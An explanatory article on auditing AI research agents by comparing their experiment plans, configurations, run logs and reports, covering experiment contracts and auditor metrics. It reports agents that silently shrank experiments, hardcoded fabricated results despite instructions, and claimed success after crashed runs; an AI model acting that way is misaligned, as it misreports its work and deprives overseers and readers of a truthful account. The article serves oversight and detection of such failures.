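# Checking AI agents' experiments against their plans by automated comparison of configurations and logs

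## What is compared when an agent's run is audited against its plan?

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out scientific work with little human supervision. In machine learning the whole experiment happens on a computer, so a single agent can propose an idea, write the code, run it and draft the paper. Sometimes the agent runs a different experiment from the one it planned. It may train on part of the dataset, pick a smaller model, stop early or substitute another method, and then leave the change out of the paper. An audit compares the plan with a record of the run and lists where the two differ. Software can do much of this work. A program compares the settings, and a language model looks for differences that no setting captures.

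*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an early case. The researchers independently ran the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced in 2024, on a small film-recommendation task. One idea they gave it was their own e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation tests a model by splitting the data into k parts, training k times, and scoring each trained model on the part left out of its training. The e-fold variant adjusts the number of parts to save energy. The agent planned to test e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2. It also failed to re-run the k-fold baseline, and its results showed e-fold outperforming k-fold. Beel and colleagues call that result impossible because e-fold, by design, cannot outperform k-fold.

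Beel and colleagues' evaluation does not describe what the manuscript claimed about the four settings. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write in a later perspective paper, *From Fluent to Verifiable*, that later code revisions narrowed the test to one setting while the final write-up still described the broader one. The test was probably narrow from the start, though, because the original evaluation's table of code changes gives 818 characters for this experiment in the first round of editing and no net change in the next four. The claim about the write-up appears only in the perspective paper, but it is plausible, since Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts, including discrepancies in hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training).

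The system was an early one that ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. By March 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Nature* that one AI Scientist manuscript scored above the average human acceptance threshold at a workshop. The cross-validation case is therefore poor evidence of how often current agents fail. It still illustrates the failure well, partly because of how the system's own reviewer module judged its papers. The module recommended rejecting all seven, mostly on reasonable grounds such as the single small dataset, but according to Beel and colleagues it identified none of the truly serious faults. It worked from text extracted from the finished PDF, and that text could have been the same whether or not the code held e at 2.

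### The four records

An auditor who wants to catch such a case needs more than the paper. Four records matter.

- The **plan** is the statement, fixed before the run, of what experiment the agent will do: data, model, training, method, comparisons and measures. It may be a paragraph of prose or an experiment contract, meaning a plan in machine-readable fields with allowed values.
- The **declared configuration** is the set of settings that stand in the code or configuration file, or that the agent states it used.
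- The **executed configuration** is the set of settings that actually took effect during the run.
- The **final report** is what the agent wrote for its readers.

The declared and executed configurations usually match. They can differ, for instance, when a configuration file specifies 50,000 training examples but the function that loads the data cuts the list at 5,000, or when someone overrides the file with a command-line option.

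Four records make six pairs, and agreement in one pair guarantees nothing about the others. Take an invented experiment whose plan calls for 50,000 training examples, and four ways it might go:

| Run | Plan | Declared | Executed | Report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | The loading code cut the data |
| B | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | The agent edited the file, then wrote the report from the plan |
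| C | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | The agent edited the file and reported the new number |
| D | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | The file was left over from a test; a command-line option overrode it |

The cut in run A is the hardest to detect, because the plan, the configuration file and the paper all agree and only the executed configuration shows it. In run B the file matches the run and the paper matches the plan, so an auditor who checked only those two pairs would find nothing. In run C the experiment changed, but the paper accurately reports what was run. In run D the agent did exactly what it planned, and an auditor who compared only the plan with the configuration file would raise a false alarm. The cross-validation case resembles run B if the code openly set e to 2, and run A if the code listed four values and a bug stopped it from using them. Beel and colleagues' description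 fits either.

Two of the six comparisons answer an audit's main questions. Comparing the plan with the executed configuration shows whether the agent deviated, and comparing the executed configuration with the report shows whether it told the reader. The other four take less work or help to locate the fault. An auditor can compare the plan with the declared configuration before the job starts and avoid a wrong run. A mismatch between the declared and executed configurations narrows the search to the steps between the file and the run. An outside reader can compare the declared configuration with the report using a published paper and its code. When this comparison concerns the method, it checks method-code alignment, meaning whether the code implements the method in the report.

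Comparing the plan with the report is the weakest check, because an agent can write the report directly from the plan. Rasheed and colleagues similarly argue that automated reviewers often rely on the same evidence as the agent that wrote the paper, and so end up checking whether the paper is consistent with itself.

### Disclosed, undisclosed and harmless deviations

A deviation is any difference between the plan and the executed configuration or method. Many deviations are legitimate. Papoyan (2025) describes one made by a human researcher in *AI Scientist in Practice*, a student replication of Beel and colleagues' evaluation. The original protocol had the system generate ten ideas, but Papoyan lowered the number to five to limit the cost of calls to OpenAI's models. He reports the old value, the new value and the reason, so a reader can decide whether the change matters.

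That is a disclosed deviation. A deviation is undisclosed if the report does not mention it. Run C above is a borderline case because its report correctly gives the figure of 5,000 but does not say that the agent had planned to use ten times as many. A lenient auditor would accept the accurate figure, while a strict one would want the report to state the change, as Papoyan did. Either rule is workable, but the auditor should choose one before counting because the choice affects the total.

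Changing the plan can also be good research. An agent that finds test examples mixed into its training data should remove them, whatever the plan specified. Treating every difference as a fault would push agents to follow bad plans exactly, which is worse than having no audit. So a sensible audit looks for differences that the agent's report omits.

Whether a deviation is harmless depends on the claim the run is meant to support, not on whether the agent disclosed it. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce published physics results. One task called for solving a full set of equations for the structure of atomic nuclei, but the agent solved a much simpler equation instead. Its binding energies and nuclear radii came out reasonably well, so the substitution might have done little damage to a paper about those quantities. But its energies for individual particles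 were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 MeV.

An agent's belief that a change from the plan made no difference is a weak reason to leave it out of the report, because readers then have no chance to disagree.

### Why agents deviate

PRBench also provides evidence about causes. It consists of 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics, each based on a paper that experts had already reproduced. The agent receives the paper and instructions, then must write the code from scratch and produce the numbers in a sealed computing environment, with 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of about 13 minutes to 6 hours, depending on the task. The tasks are physics simulations, and the strongest agent ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. The pressures on the agent can therefore be generalized to machine-learning runs and newer models more safely than the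 scores can.

Memory and time limits are the plainest of these pressures. Qiu and colleagues describe agents that ran out of memory because they built full matrices where the problem needed a compressed form, and agents that hit the time limit because their choice of step size or iteration limit made the calculation too slow. A dataset that fails to download would leave an agent with much the same choice of stopping, reporting the obstacle, or substituting something that runs. The PRBench analysis lists no failed downloads, so this last cause is an inference.

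The most worrying finding in the paper is that some agents fabricated results. Qiu and colleagues saw this in several tasks, though they give no count. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, poor convergence or slowness, and did not find the cause. It then produced the required output files from simplified formulas, hand-fitted curves or numbers typed directly into the code. In one many-particle simulation, the agent's code looked complete, but its main stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that drew the figures skipped the simulation and plotted an exponential decay with constants the agent had written in. Several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The files had the right names and format, and the fabrication was hard to spot from the files alone.

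The task instructions had explicitly forbidden hardcoded outputs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the breach partly to "instruction drift", in which the agent's actions gradually depart from the original instructions over a long run of coding and debugging. This is their interpretation of the traces, and they did not measure the effect, for example by comparing short runs with long ones. Rasheed and colleagues offer a mechanism that would fit. In current agents, the experimental requirements exist only as text in the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at once. As the run gets longer, the requirements compete with code, error messages and earlier attempts, and language models attend less reliably to material in the middle of a long input. A requirement from step 1 may no longer affect how the agent revises its code at step 15. Rasheed and colleagues also did not test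 their explanation experimentally, but it implies that the plan should be kept outside the agent's context.

Other deviations occur without pressure. Papers and plans leave details open, and Qiu and colleagues found that agents tend to fill the gaps with whatever is most common in their training data. In one case, the agent replaced an older paper's formulation with the modern convention, then misread one of the paper's symbols as belonging to the modern version and mixed the two formulations. Some deviations are plain bugs, such as a reversed condition or a missing transformation. The code often still runs to the end without an error message and produces plausible output.

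"Undisclosed" describes the report and implies nothing about intent, since an agent cannot disclose a bug it has not noticed. The agent that typed in its decay constants and the agent that reversed a condition by mistake both gave readers a false account of the experiment. Comparing records can flag either problem without showing whether the agent meant to deceive.

### How to score an auditor

An auditor, whether a program or a person, makes two kinds of mistakes. It misses deviations, and it flags runs that followed their plans. In an invented example, an auditor examines 100 runs, 20 of which deviate from their plans in exactly one respect each.

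| | Auditor flags the run | Auditor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run deviates | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Run is faithful | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

**Recall** is the share of real deviations that the auditor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The five it misses are **false negatives**. The **false positive rate** is the share of faithful runs that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of its flags that are real deviations, here 15 of 23, or about 65%.

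Precision depends heavily on how common deviations are, which is easy to forget when reading a published score. If the same auditor checks 1,000 runs of which only 40 deviate, and its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, it catches 30 of the deviating runs and also flags 96 of the 960 faithful ones. Its precision drops to about 24%, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

The remaining measure, **coverage**, describes the records the auditor has to work with. It is the share of possible deviations that fall on something both specified in the plan and recorded in the run. Say an auditor lists ten ways in which an experiment could depart from its plan. The plan fixes a value for eight of them, and the logs record six of those eight. Coverage is 60%, and no comparison of plan with log, however careful, can flag the other four. The figure depends on who draws up the list, so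 two coverage figures are comparable only if they share one. (Rasheed and colleagues define a "provenance coverage" that is a different quantity: the share of a report's claims that a reader can trace all the way back to their sources.)

A program can have high coverage and low recall even if it compares its fields perfectly, because coverage is based on all the deviations that could happen and recall only on those that did. If 15 of the 20 deviating runs in the table had deviated only on the four unrecorded items, a perfect comparison of the recorded items would flag at most five runs. Recall would then be no higher than 25%, even with 60% coverage.

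## How can a plan be written so that a program can check it?

Suppose a plan reads: "We will fine-tune the small model on the full dataset for three epochs and compare its accuracy with the baseline." Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. A colleague would understand this plan, but a program could check little besides the three epochs, because "small", "full" and "the baseline" are too vague to compare with a log.

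An experiment contract replaces such words with fields. Each field has a type, a unit if it holds a quantity, an exact value or a tolerance, and a rule for who may amend it. The invented sentence might become:

| Words in the plan | Field | Type and unit | Allowed value | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the small model" | Starting weights | content hash | exact match | researcher |
| "the full dataset" | Training file | content hash | exact match | researcher |
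| "the full dataset" | Rows read per epoch | integer, rows | 50,000 | researcher |
| "three epochs" | Epochs completed | integer, epochs | 3 | researcher |
| "accuracy" | Measure | one of a fixed list | accuracy on the test file | nobody, once a result exists |
| "the baseline" | Baseline runs | integer, runs | 5, same data and epochs | researcher |
| (not stated) | Examples per weight update | integer, examples | 64 | researcher |
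| (not stated) | Examples in memory at once | integer, examples | 1 to 64 | agent, with a log entry |

A program can't check the word "full" because its meaning depends on what counts as the dataset. An agent that downloads a 5,000-row sample and trains on every row has, in a sense, used the full dataset. Requiring 50,000 rows rules that out, but the agent could still train on 50,000 rows of something else. A content hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes, identifies the right file, since in practice two different files never share a hash. The loading code can still drop rows from that file, so the contract needs both the file's hash and the number of rows that training read.

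A file's hash changes if the same rows are saved in a different order, and a mismatch doesn't show what differs. The planner also needs the file when writing the contract, which is awkward if finding the data is part of the agent's job.

A plan should also identify models exactly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template in which researchers give an exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". For models with downloadable weights, they also give the hash of the checkpoint (the saved weights) and any quantization (storage of the weights at lower numerical precision). The template also has fields for sampling settings, token limits, timeouts and retries.

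Some fields in the plan will have no matching entry in the log, and for these the checker should return "uncertain". *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this rule in a checklist for studies run by software. If a missing value counted as a pass, an agent could pass more checks by recording less.

### What the agent may change

The last two rows of the table look almost the same but have different rules. If a graphics card can't hold 64 examples at once, the agent can process them in four groups of 16, add up the gradients (the corrections computed from each group) and update the weights once. For most networks, this gives the same training as processing all 64 together, but cutting the number of examples per update to 16 changes the training.

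A general list of harmless settings won't work. Waks and Glocker (2026) point out in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that changing the batch size can alter the course of training and, in networks that normalize over each batch, the statistics used for normalization. They conclude that each contract has to declare whether a given change stays within the approved study.

Waks and Glocker's preprint proposes "study contracts" with eight parts: the question and the scope of the claim, the data, the conditions to compare, the measures and decision rules, a list of expected runs, the evidence that each claim requires, the approval record, and an adaptation policy. The adaptation policy lets an agent respond to what it finds by setting out in advance which choices it may make during the study, what range it may search and when it must stop. Anything outside those limits needs a formal amendment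 or counts as exploratory. Their software enforces only a small part of this so far, mainly rules for retrying failed jobs.

A list of expected runs is easy to write and helps a checker detect missing ones. If a contract calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, a paper on those 20 can be internally consistent, and a reader has no reason to suspect that four are missing. A checker with the list must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so an agent cannot improve its success rate by repeating failed runs.

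Waks and Glocker also argue that an auditor needs the contract. A finished study might lack a results file that is required under one contract and optional under another. The study is the same under either contract, so an auditor who sees only the study must give the same answer in both cases, however capable the auditor is.

Their small experiment is consistent with this. They built eight pairs of study packages, one clean and one with a planted fault in each pair, and showed the packages one at a time to 18 language models without the approved contract. When the fault left a contradiction inside the package, such as unequal training budgets for the methods compared, 16 to 18 of the models flagged it. Only one flagged a missing results file, and two flagged a missing statement of how the data had been split. The prompt included an instruction to abstain if there was too little information,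 so some of the low counts may reflect correct behavior. A contract checker caught all eight faults and blocked none of the clean packages, but it used a rule written for the specific fault in each pair, so the result is almost no evidence of how well it would catch faults nobody anticipated.

### ABE-Ralph: contracts for reproducing papers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built contracts into a working system in August 2026. An agent in their system, ABE-Ralph, has to reproduce a published machine-learning paper, so the paper serves as the plan. The contract is a YAML file, a plain-text format of labelled values, and its constraints fall into three classes:

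- **Structural constraints** name the parts that the code must contain. For U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images, these might be the decoder and the skip connections.
- **Procedural constraints** cover the data, the training and the bounds on hyperparameters. One example is a minimum number of training examples, which should stop an agent from quietly shrinking the dataset.
- **Evaluative constraints** state the measures, whether higher or lower is better, and the claims under test.

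The agent reads the contract, looks for the real dataset, finds reference code, drafts a design, tries the code on 5 to 10 samples, runs the experiment and writes a report. In the strict setting, the run stops if the agent cannot find the dataset, which keeps the agent from inventing data.

A recovery rule limits what the agent may change when a run exceeds the available memory. An agent without the rule might shrink the input images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels. ABE-Ralph's agent has to keep the image size and may instead accumulate gradients or halve the number of examples it processes at once. The idea is sound, but Yu and colleagues offer these two repairs as alternatives. Halving without accumulating changes the number of examples per update, and elsewhere they give an unreported cut in batch size as an example of silent degradation. Separate fields for the number of examples processed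 at once and the number per update, as in the invented contract, would remove the ambiguity.

#### Three checks and one verdict

After the run, three checks each return 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

The numerical check compares the new result *m* and its baseline *b* with the published values *m\** and *b\**. It requires that *m* − *b* have the same sign as *m\** − *b\**, so the method must still beat the baseline if it did in the paper. It also requires |*m* − *m\**| / |*m\**| ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. The semantic check tests whether the code, the logs and the paper's hypotheses agree. The structural check parses the code, compares its network of function calls with that of a reference version, and verifies that the required parts are present.

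The verdict is the product of the three check results: V = V_quant × V_qual × V_struct. A single 0 makes the product 0, so a run passes only if it passes every check.

That makes the numerical check a serious problem for an audit of fidelity. If the published score is 0.78 and the tolerance is 5%, the new score must lie between about 0.74 and 0.82. An agent that follows the protocol exactly but gets 0.70, perhaps because the original experiment had a lucky random seed, receives a verdict of 0. It has failed to replicate the result, and finding such failures is one of the main reasons for repeating an experiment. The check also creates a bad incentive, because the contract gives the agent the target score. An agent inclined to type in its results, as some did in Qiu and colleagues' physics tasks, would know which number to enter.

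An audit of fidelity should drop the expected result from the verdict and report it separately.

#### A sample contract

The appendix to *Beyond Execution* prints one contract in full, for Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a 2020 method for finding text passages that answer a question. Some of the contract's fields are precise. They set the expected share of questions with a correct passage among the top 20 at 0.78, with a reasonable range of 0.73 to 0.80, and allow 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

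The fields that matter most for catching a reduced experiment are loose or absent. The contract identifies the two datasets, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, by name only, with no row count or hash, although Yu and colleagues use a minimum row count as an example of a procedural constraint. A note permits "smaller batch sizes, and fewer epochs" without a lower limit, so any number of epochs above zero would comply. It also allows the agent to evaluate an existing checkpoint if full training is infeasible. The tolerances conflict too, since a score of 0.735 is inside the reasonable range but misses 0.78 by more than the 5% given in the note. According to its metadata, GPT-4.1 wrote this contract. Using a language model to turn papers into contracts saves work, but someone then has to check the contract.

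The appendix also prints the checking algorithms, and they do less than the equations promise:

- The numerical check looks for the names of the datasets and the method in the results file. It compares no numbers, and the step that reaches the final decision ignores its outcome.
- The semantic check gives a language model the paper's claims and the agent's own report. It does not supply the code or the logs.
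- The structural check searches the main program file for the modules that the contract lists as critical. The DPR contract lists none, so the search has nothing to look for.

If the software works as printed, the verdict on DPR depends almost entirely on the weakest of the six comparisons, in which a language model compares the plan with the agent's report. This model judges whether the report supports the paper's claims, so a run that followed the plan but did not replicate the paper's results would still be likely to fail the check.

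After the first attempt in this workflow, the agent reviews its own results, patches the code and runs it again. The loop ends when the agent declares the hypotheses supported or the optimization finished, or when it runs out of retries. An agent that is allowed to revise an experiment until the hypothesis holds can produce a favorable result without violating any field in the contract. The contract should therefore fix the number of attempts, and the report should list every attempt.

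#### What the 30 runs showed

Yu and colleagues ran ABE-Ralph on 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. They classified 13 runs as clean and found one or more problems in the other 17:

| Category | Runs | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | DDIM, an image generator: 4 of 12 planned conditions finished |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | ColBERT, a search model: the agent left out the difficult negative examples from training |
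| Method integrity collapse | 5 | BERT, a language model: the agent chose its own test tasks in place of the paper's |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | Vision Transformer: it lost to older networks after training on little data |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | GraphSAGE, a graph network: the results file had "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

The categories overlap, so the counts add up to 33. Incomplete execution affected all but one of the problem runs, and Yu and colleagues attribute it mostly to limits on memory and time. A contract makes departures easier to find but does not guarantee that an agent will comply. The agent had the contract in all 30 runs and still departed from it in many.

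Some of the cases are clearly ones an audit should catch. In the run on PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, all nine experiments in simulated robot control crashed, but the report still claimed success at continuous control based on CartPole, a simple balancing game with discrete moves. In the run on PEGASUS, a summarization model, the pretrained weights failed to download, so the agent instead trained a model from scratch for three epochs on 50,000 samples.

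Other cases are trivial deviations or not deviations at all. A results file with the wrong label is a formatting error. In the run on Improved DDPM, another image generator, the "method integrity collapse" was unstable training that removed the expected gain in quality. As described, that is a failed replication, but the software put it in the same category as replacing the method. The software assigns categories by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch" and "upper bound", but "from scratch" could also describe a run whose plan called for training from scratch.

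The main text and the appendix also describe some examples differently. The main text presents DPR as a case of mislabelled results, while the appendix lists it as clean, with every check passed. For RAG, a method that retrieves documents before it answers, the main text describes an agent that replaced the text generator with string lookups, while the appendix describes a generator that answered from memory after retrieval failed. The categories are probably a fair guide to what goes wrong, but the percentages need more caution.

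Yu and colleagues report no independent labelling of the runs. They call a run clean if it passes all three checks, so the auditor's verdict also serves as the correct answer. Any deviating run that the checks missed would be counted among the 13 clean runs. Even if all 17 flagged runs really deviated, recall would be 100% if none of the clean runs did, 85% (17 of 20) if three did, and 68% (17 of 25) if eight did. Without independent labels, ABE-Ralph's recall and false positive rate are both unknown. Measuring them would require people to examine the code and logs of all 30 runs without seeing the verdicts.

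#### The ablation

An ablation removed one layer of the system at a time to measure how much each contributes. The complete system scored 44.2 out of 100. The score fell by 5.5 points without the semantic layer, 1.6 without the structural layer, and 0.7 without the numerical layer. Removing the semantic layer also made the scores vary much more. Yu and colleagues conclude that the semantic check matters most for containing these failures.

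The result doesn't support that conclusion well because, according to the appendix, the ablation deleted instructions from the agent's prompt and did not change the checking software. For the semantic layer, it removed the instructions to audit the work in depth and look for root causes. For the structural layer, it removed the search for reference code and some guidance on coding. The score is a weighted average of the design of the code, its reliability, the rigor of the evaluation and the completeness of the work. So the 5.5 points suggest that an agent does better work when told to examine it closely, but they don't show how many deviations each check catches.

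### FARS: a contract as an ordered list of tasks

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the contract in *FARS* for a different problem. FARS takes research from idea to finished paper without human help, and it produced 166 papers in its first public deployment. Tang and colleagues observe that agents on long projects tend to attempt everything in one pass and to declare a task complete after a shallow attempt, so their contract breaks the study into small pieces.

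A planning agent reads the research proposal and writes the contract in JSON, another plain-text format of labelled values. The contract's items fall into five categories, in this order: environment setup, baseline experiments, main experiments, evaluation of whether the method works, and further analysis. Each item contains ordered steps with concrete instructions. A program outside the agent gives it one item at a time and records progress. This fits Rasheed and colleagues' argument for keeping the plan outside the agent's context.

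FARS checks the work at three points:

1. Before the experiments, software validates the contract's format, required fields, category names and order. If it finds a fault, it sends specific feedback and the planning agent tries again.
2. Before each item, the experiment agent writes an execution plan. A separate reviewing agent compares this with the original proposal, and the two repeat the exchange until the reviewer approves.
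3. After each item, the experiment agent assesses its own work, and a program checks that the outputs are complete.

The review in step 2 is the most valuable of these because it can stop a wrong experiment before it uses any computing time. ABE-Ralph has no separate reviewer at that stage. Tang and colleagues describe no step that compares the approved plan with the settings that took effect. A contract can have valid JSON, correct categories and the right order while one of its steps reads "train on the full dataset", and an item can produce every expected output after training on a tenth of the data. Human reviewers with access to the code and logs found papers whose described methods differed from the code.

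The two designs would combine well because FARS has the better procedure, with a separate reviewer and an external record of progress, and ABE-Ralph better defines what a field should contain. Neither system's published description includes a full set of exact values with a rule for amending each one.

### Amending the contract

An agent that finds a mistake in its plan needs a legitimate way to fix it. Researchers who study people have long dealt with this through preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan before they collect data. By convention, they distinguish minor deviations from major amendments, and planned analyses from exploratory ones.

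Chen and colleagues adapt the practice to studies that run as software. Researchers record every change in a dated log that they may add to but never edit. Each entry gives the reason for the change and its effect on any data already collected. Nobody may change the criteria for success once data exist. An entry for the invented contract might read: "Version 2, 14 March. Rows per epoch: 50,000 to 49,212. Reason: 788 training rows also appear in the test file. New file hash attached. No training has started. Approved by the researcher."

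A change made after data collection needs evidence that the earlier data are still valid, and a check that anyone can rerun is much better evidence than a sentence saying so. In one of Chen and colleagues' studies, on factory scheduling, the program crashed after writing results for 37 pairs of problems. It was supposed to redraw any problem that had no workable schedule, but it did so only for the training problems. They fixed the code, kept the 37 results, and published a rerunnable check confirming that the test problem in each of those pairs had a workable schedule.

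This works less well for errors in measurement. In another study, a function altered the data as it scored them, so every method received the same score. A trial run exposed the bug before the experiment began. Chen and colleagues suspect that no such check could have saved the data if they had found the bug later, because the measurements would have been wrong. Their evidence for the whole scheme is three repairs in their own simulations, which they classified themselves. They also admit that no rule in the log limited their choice of a new budget of 100, which they picked by judgment after finding that a budget of 50 made one task mathematically impossible.

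Changing a criterion after seeing results is sometimes reasonable, but the original verdict should stay visible so that readers can see whether the change affected the conclusion. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model designs, had registered a single figure for random variation between training runs. The variation was about twice as large under one training algorithm as under the other, so *LoopTitan* used a separate figure for each and also reported the verdict under the registered rule. In one comparison, a difference of 0.0019 bits per byte counted as a real effect under the registered threshold of 0.0017 but as noise under the new threshold of 0.0021.

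Software can enforce much of this. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a program that would not start unless the hashes of 167 files matched the locked versions. Later locks listed the files that had changed. The first lock omitted the preregistration documents, and *SlowLab* recorded their hashes only afterwards. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) avoids this by including the text of the plan in each locked version, together with the code, tasks and configuration templates. The record should also give the reason for each change. For example, one amendment in the *Signed but Not Safe* log, made before any model had run, restricted the main analysis to one model because of scheduling, a harmless reason that a reader would still want to know.

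The agent must not be able to approve its own amendments to the plan. In Waks and Glocker's design, the agent may draft an amendment, but a person has to approve it through a separate, authenticated channel, and a confirmation typed into the chat doesn't count. Their test of these barriers reached only 11 of 14 unauthorized actions, and the software refused all 11.

The date of each version also needs protection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses its code repository's history to show that the plan came before the results, and acknowledges that this is weaker than registration with a third party. This evidence is even weaker when an agent can write to the repository, because the agent may be able to rewrite the history. Chen and colleagues deposited their logs on Zenodo, a public research archive that adds its own timestamp. For an agent's contract, sending the hash of each version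 to a server that the agent cannot reach would be enough.

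## How can an auditor find out what actually ran?

A contract that calls for 50,000 rows is useful only if something records how many rows the training code read. If someone types "rows: 50,000" into a configuration file, that declared value stays the same whatever the code does, so it doesn't show how many rows were read. A counter inside the training loop records an observed value, which would be 5,000 if the loading code had cut the data to that many rows. To tell the two kinds of value apart, an auditor can ask whether the recorded value would have changed if the run had gone differently.

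### Layers of evidence

Most runs can leave several records. They range from settings that someone wrote in advance to traces of the run itself:

1. **The configuration file** holds the settings that someone chose before the run. Almost anything later can override it.
2. **The resolved settings** are the values left at start-up, after the program has combined library defaults, the file and any command-line options. In run D, where a command-line option overrode an old file, they would show the correct 50,000 rows. They still miss a cut that the loading code makes afterwards.
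3. **Tracker entries** are values that the script sent to an experiment tracker, a program that stores the settings and scores of many runs so that people can compare them.
4. **The code version** is usually a Git commit, an identifier for one saved state of the code. With it, an auditor can read the line that cut the data, provided nobody edited the files after the commit.
5. **The files opened** are those that the program read or wrote. The operating system can supply this list, with a content hash for each file, even if the script's author did nothing to help.
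6. **The saved weights** are what training produced. A checkpoint of the wrong size cannot have come from the planned model.
7. **The scheduler's record** comes from the software that assigns jobs to machines on a shared cluster. It contains the hardware and the start and end times.

The scheduler's record doesn't show what the experiment contained, but it can rule out some accounts of what ran. Suppose the hardware processes at most 100 training examples per second. Three passes over 50,000 rows would take at least 25 minutes, so a job that ended after four minutes can't have completed them. A run time of 25 minutes is much weaker evidence that the passes happened, because other work could have taken just as long.

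Outside auditors often lack the later layers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released random seeds or execution traces. The share with usable traces may be lower, because a seed lets someone attempt the run again but doesn't record the original one.

### Dataset, model size, steps and method

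For the dataset, the contract already requires a content hash and a row count. The auditor should hash the file that the program opened. The rows should be counted as examples enter the model, because the loading code can drop rows after any earlier count.

Model size is easier to check, because a short program can count the parameters in a checkpoint. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters and BERT-base about 110 million, so the count would reveal whether an agent had substituted the smaller model. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small set of added weights, in which case the auditor also needs the base model. Copies of the same network have the same number of parameters however they were trained, so the auditor needs a hash to identify the starting weights. The auditor should also compare the final weights with the starting ones. If they are identical, no training took place. The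 evaluation script's log should show that it opened this checkpoint.

The number of training steps often sits in the checkpoint too. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the routine that updates the weights), counts its own updates because its formula uses the count. In the invented contract, 50,000 rows at 64 examples per update make 782 updates per epoch, including a smaller last one. Several changes to the experiment would alter the total:

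| What ran | Updates |
|---|---|
| The plan: 50,000 rows, 3 epochs, 64 examples per update | 2,346 |
| 16 examples at a time, gradients accumulated over four groups | 2,346 |
| 5,000 rows | 237 |
| 2 epochs | 1,564 |
| 16 examples per update | 9,375 |

Of the four changes, only the one that the contract allows leaves the total number of updates the same. But the total can't distinguish every combination of changes. For example, thirty passes over 5,000 rows give 2,370 updates, which a loose tolerance would accept, so the loop should also count distinct rows. The simplest optimizers don't count updates, and a run that resumes from an earlier checkpoint may continue the old count. Many agents also save the weights without the optimizer's state, because Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, which triples the size of the file.

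The method is the hardest of the four to check. The best evidence is a list of the functions the program executed, with their arguments and code. In Beel and colleagues' cross-validation case, such a list would have shown e = 2 in every call. In the physics simulation that Qiu and colleagues describe, where the plotting scripts drew curves from constants, a log of opened files would have shown that the scripts never read simulation output. But a function called "train_with_hard_negatives" could contain anything, so a person or a language model still has to read it and judge whether it implements the planned method.

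### What experiment trackers store

An auditor inside a research team usually starts with an experiment tracker. Two common ones are MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service. In the basic workflow that Weights & Biases documents, the script starts a run, stores a dictionary of settings such as the learning rate, and sends scores to the tracker during training.

A tracker usually stores the values that the code passes to it. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide from an AI research institute at Harvard, gives an example dictionary in which the user has typed a batch size of 64, 20 epochs and "v3" as the dataset version. If the data loader's own code sets the batch size to 16, the tracker still shows 64, and "v3" stays in the record whatever file the script opens. Weights & Biases can also load default values from a file, which the script may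 override, so the stored dictionary can be a resolved configuration, but the training code may not use it. Programmers can reduce this risk by making the training code read its settings from the same dictionary.

The parameters in an MLflow log are whatever the script declares, and an older page of MLflow's documentation defines them as key-value pairs "of your choice". Scores can be declarations too. An example in MLflow's guide to its logging functions records a measure called "quality" whose value is twice the loop counter. The example only shows the syntax and involves no model, but MLflow would store the numbers exactly as it stores a real accuracy. The script also supplies the step numbers in a tracker's chart, so they are not read from the optimizer.

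#### Automatic logging

Automatic logging comes closer to observing what ran. With one added line of code, MLflow starts recording whenever the script calls a supported library's training function. For scikit-learn, a library of mostly classical machine-learning methods, it takes the settings from the model object. If the configuration file specifies a random forest of 100 decision trees and the script builds one with 10, MLflow records 10.

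Automatic logging has large gaps for the experiments that agents usually run. For PyTorch, the library behind much neural-network research, MLflow's automatic logging covers only models trained through PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that supplies the training loop. An agent that writes its own loop gets no automatic record of its settings. Even with Lightning, MLflow omits any setting left at its default in the call that starts training, and it records the parameters of only one optimizer if a model has several. A contract field that depends on one of these missing values would have to be marked "uncertain" under Chen and colleagues' rule for missing entries.

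#### Dataset records

MLflow can also store a dataset's name, source, row count and digest (a short hash). It computes the row count and digest from the table that the script passes to the logging function, so they are observations only of that table. In the documentation's example, one line logs a table of 4,898 wines and a separate line would train the model. A script that logged all 4,898 rows and then trained on the first 500 would leave a record of 4,898.

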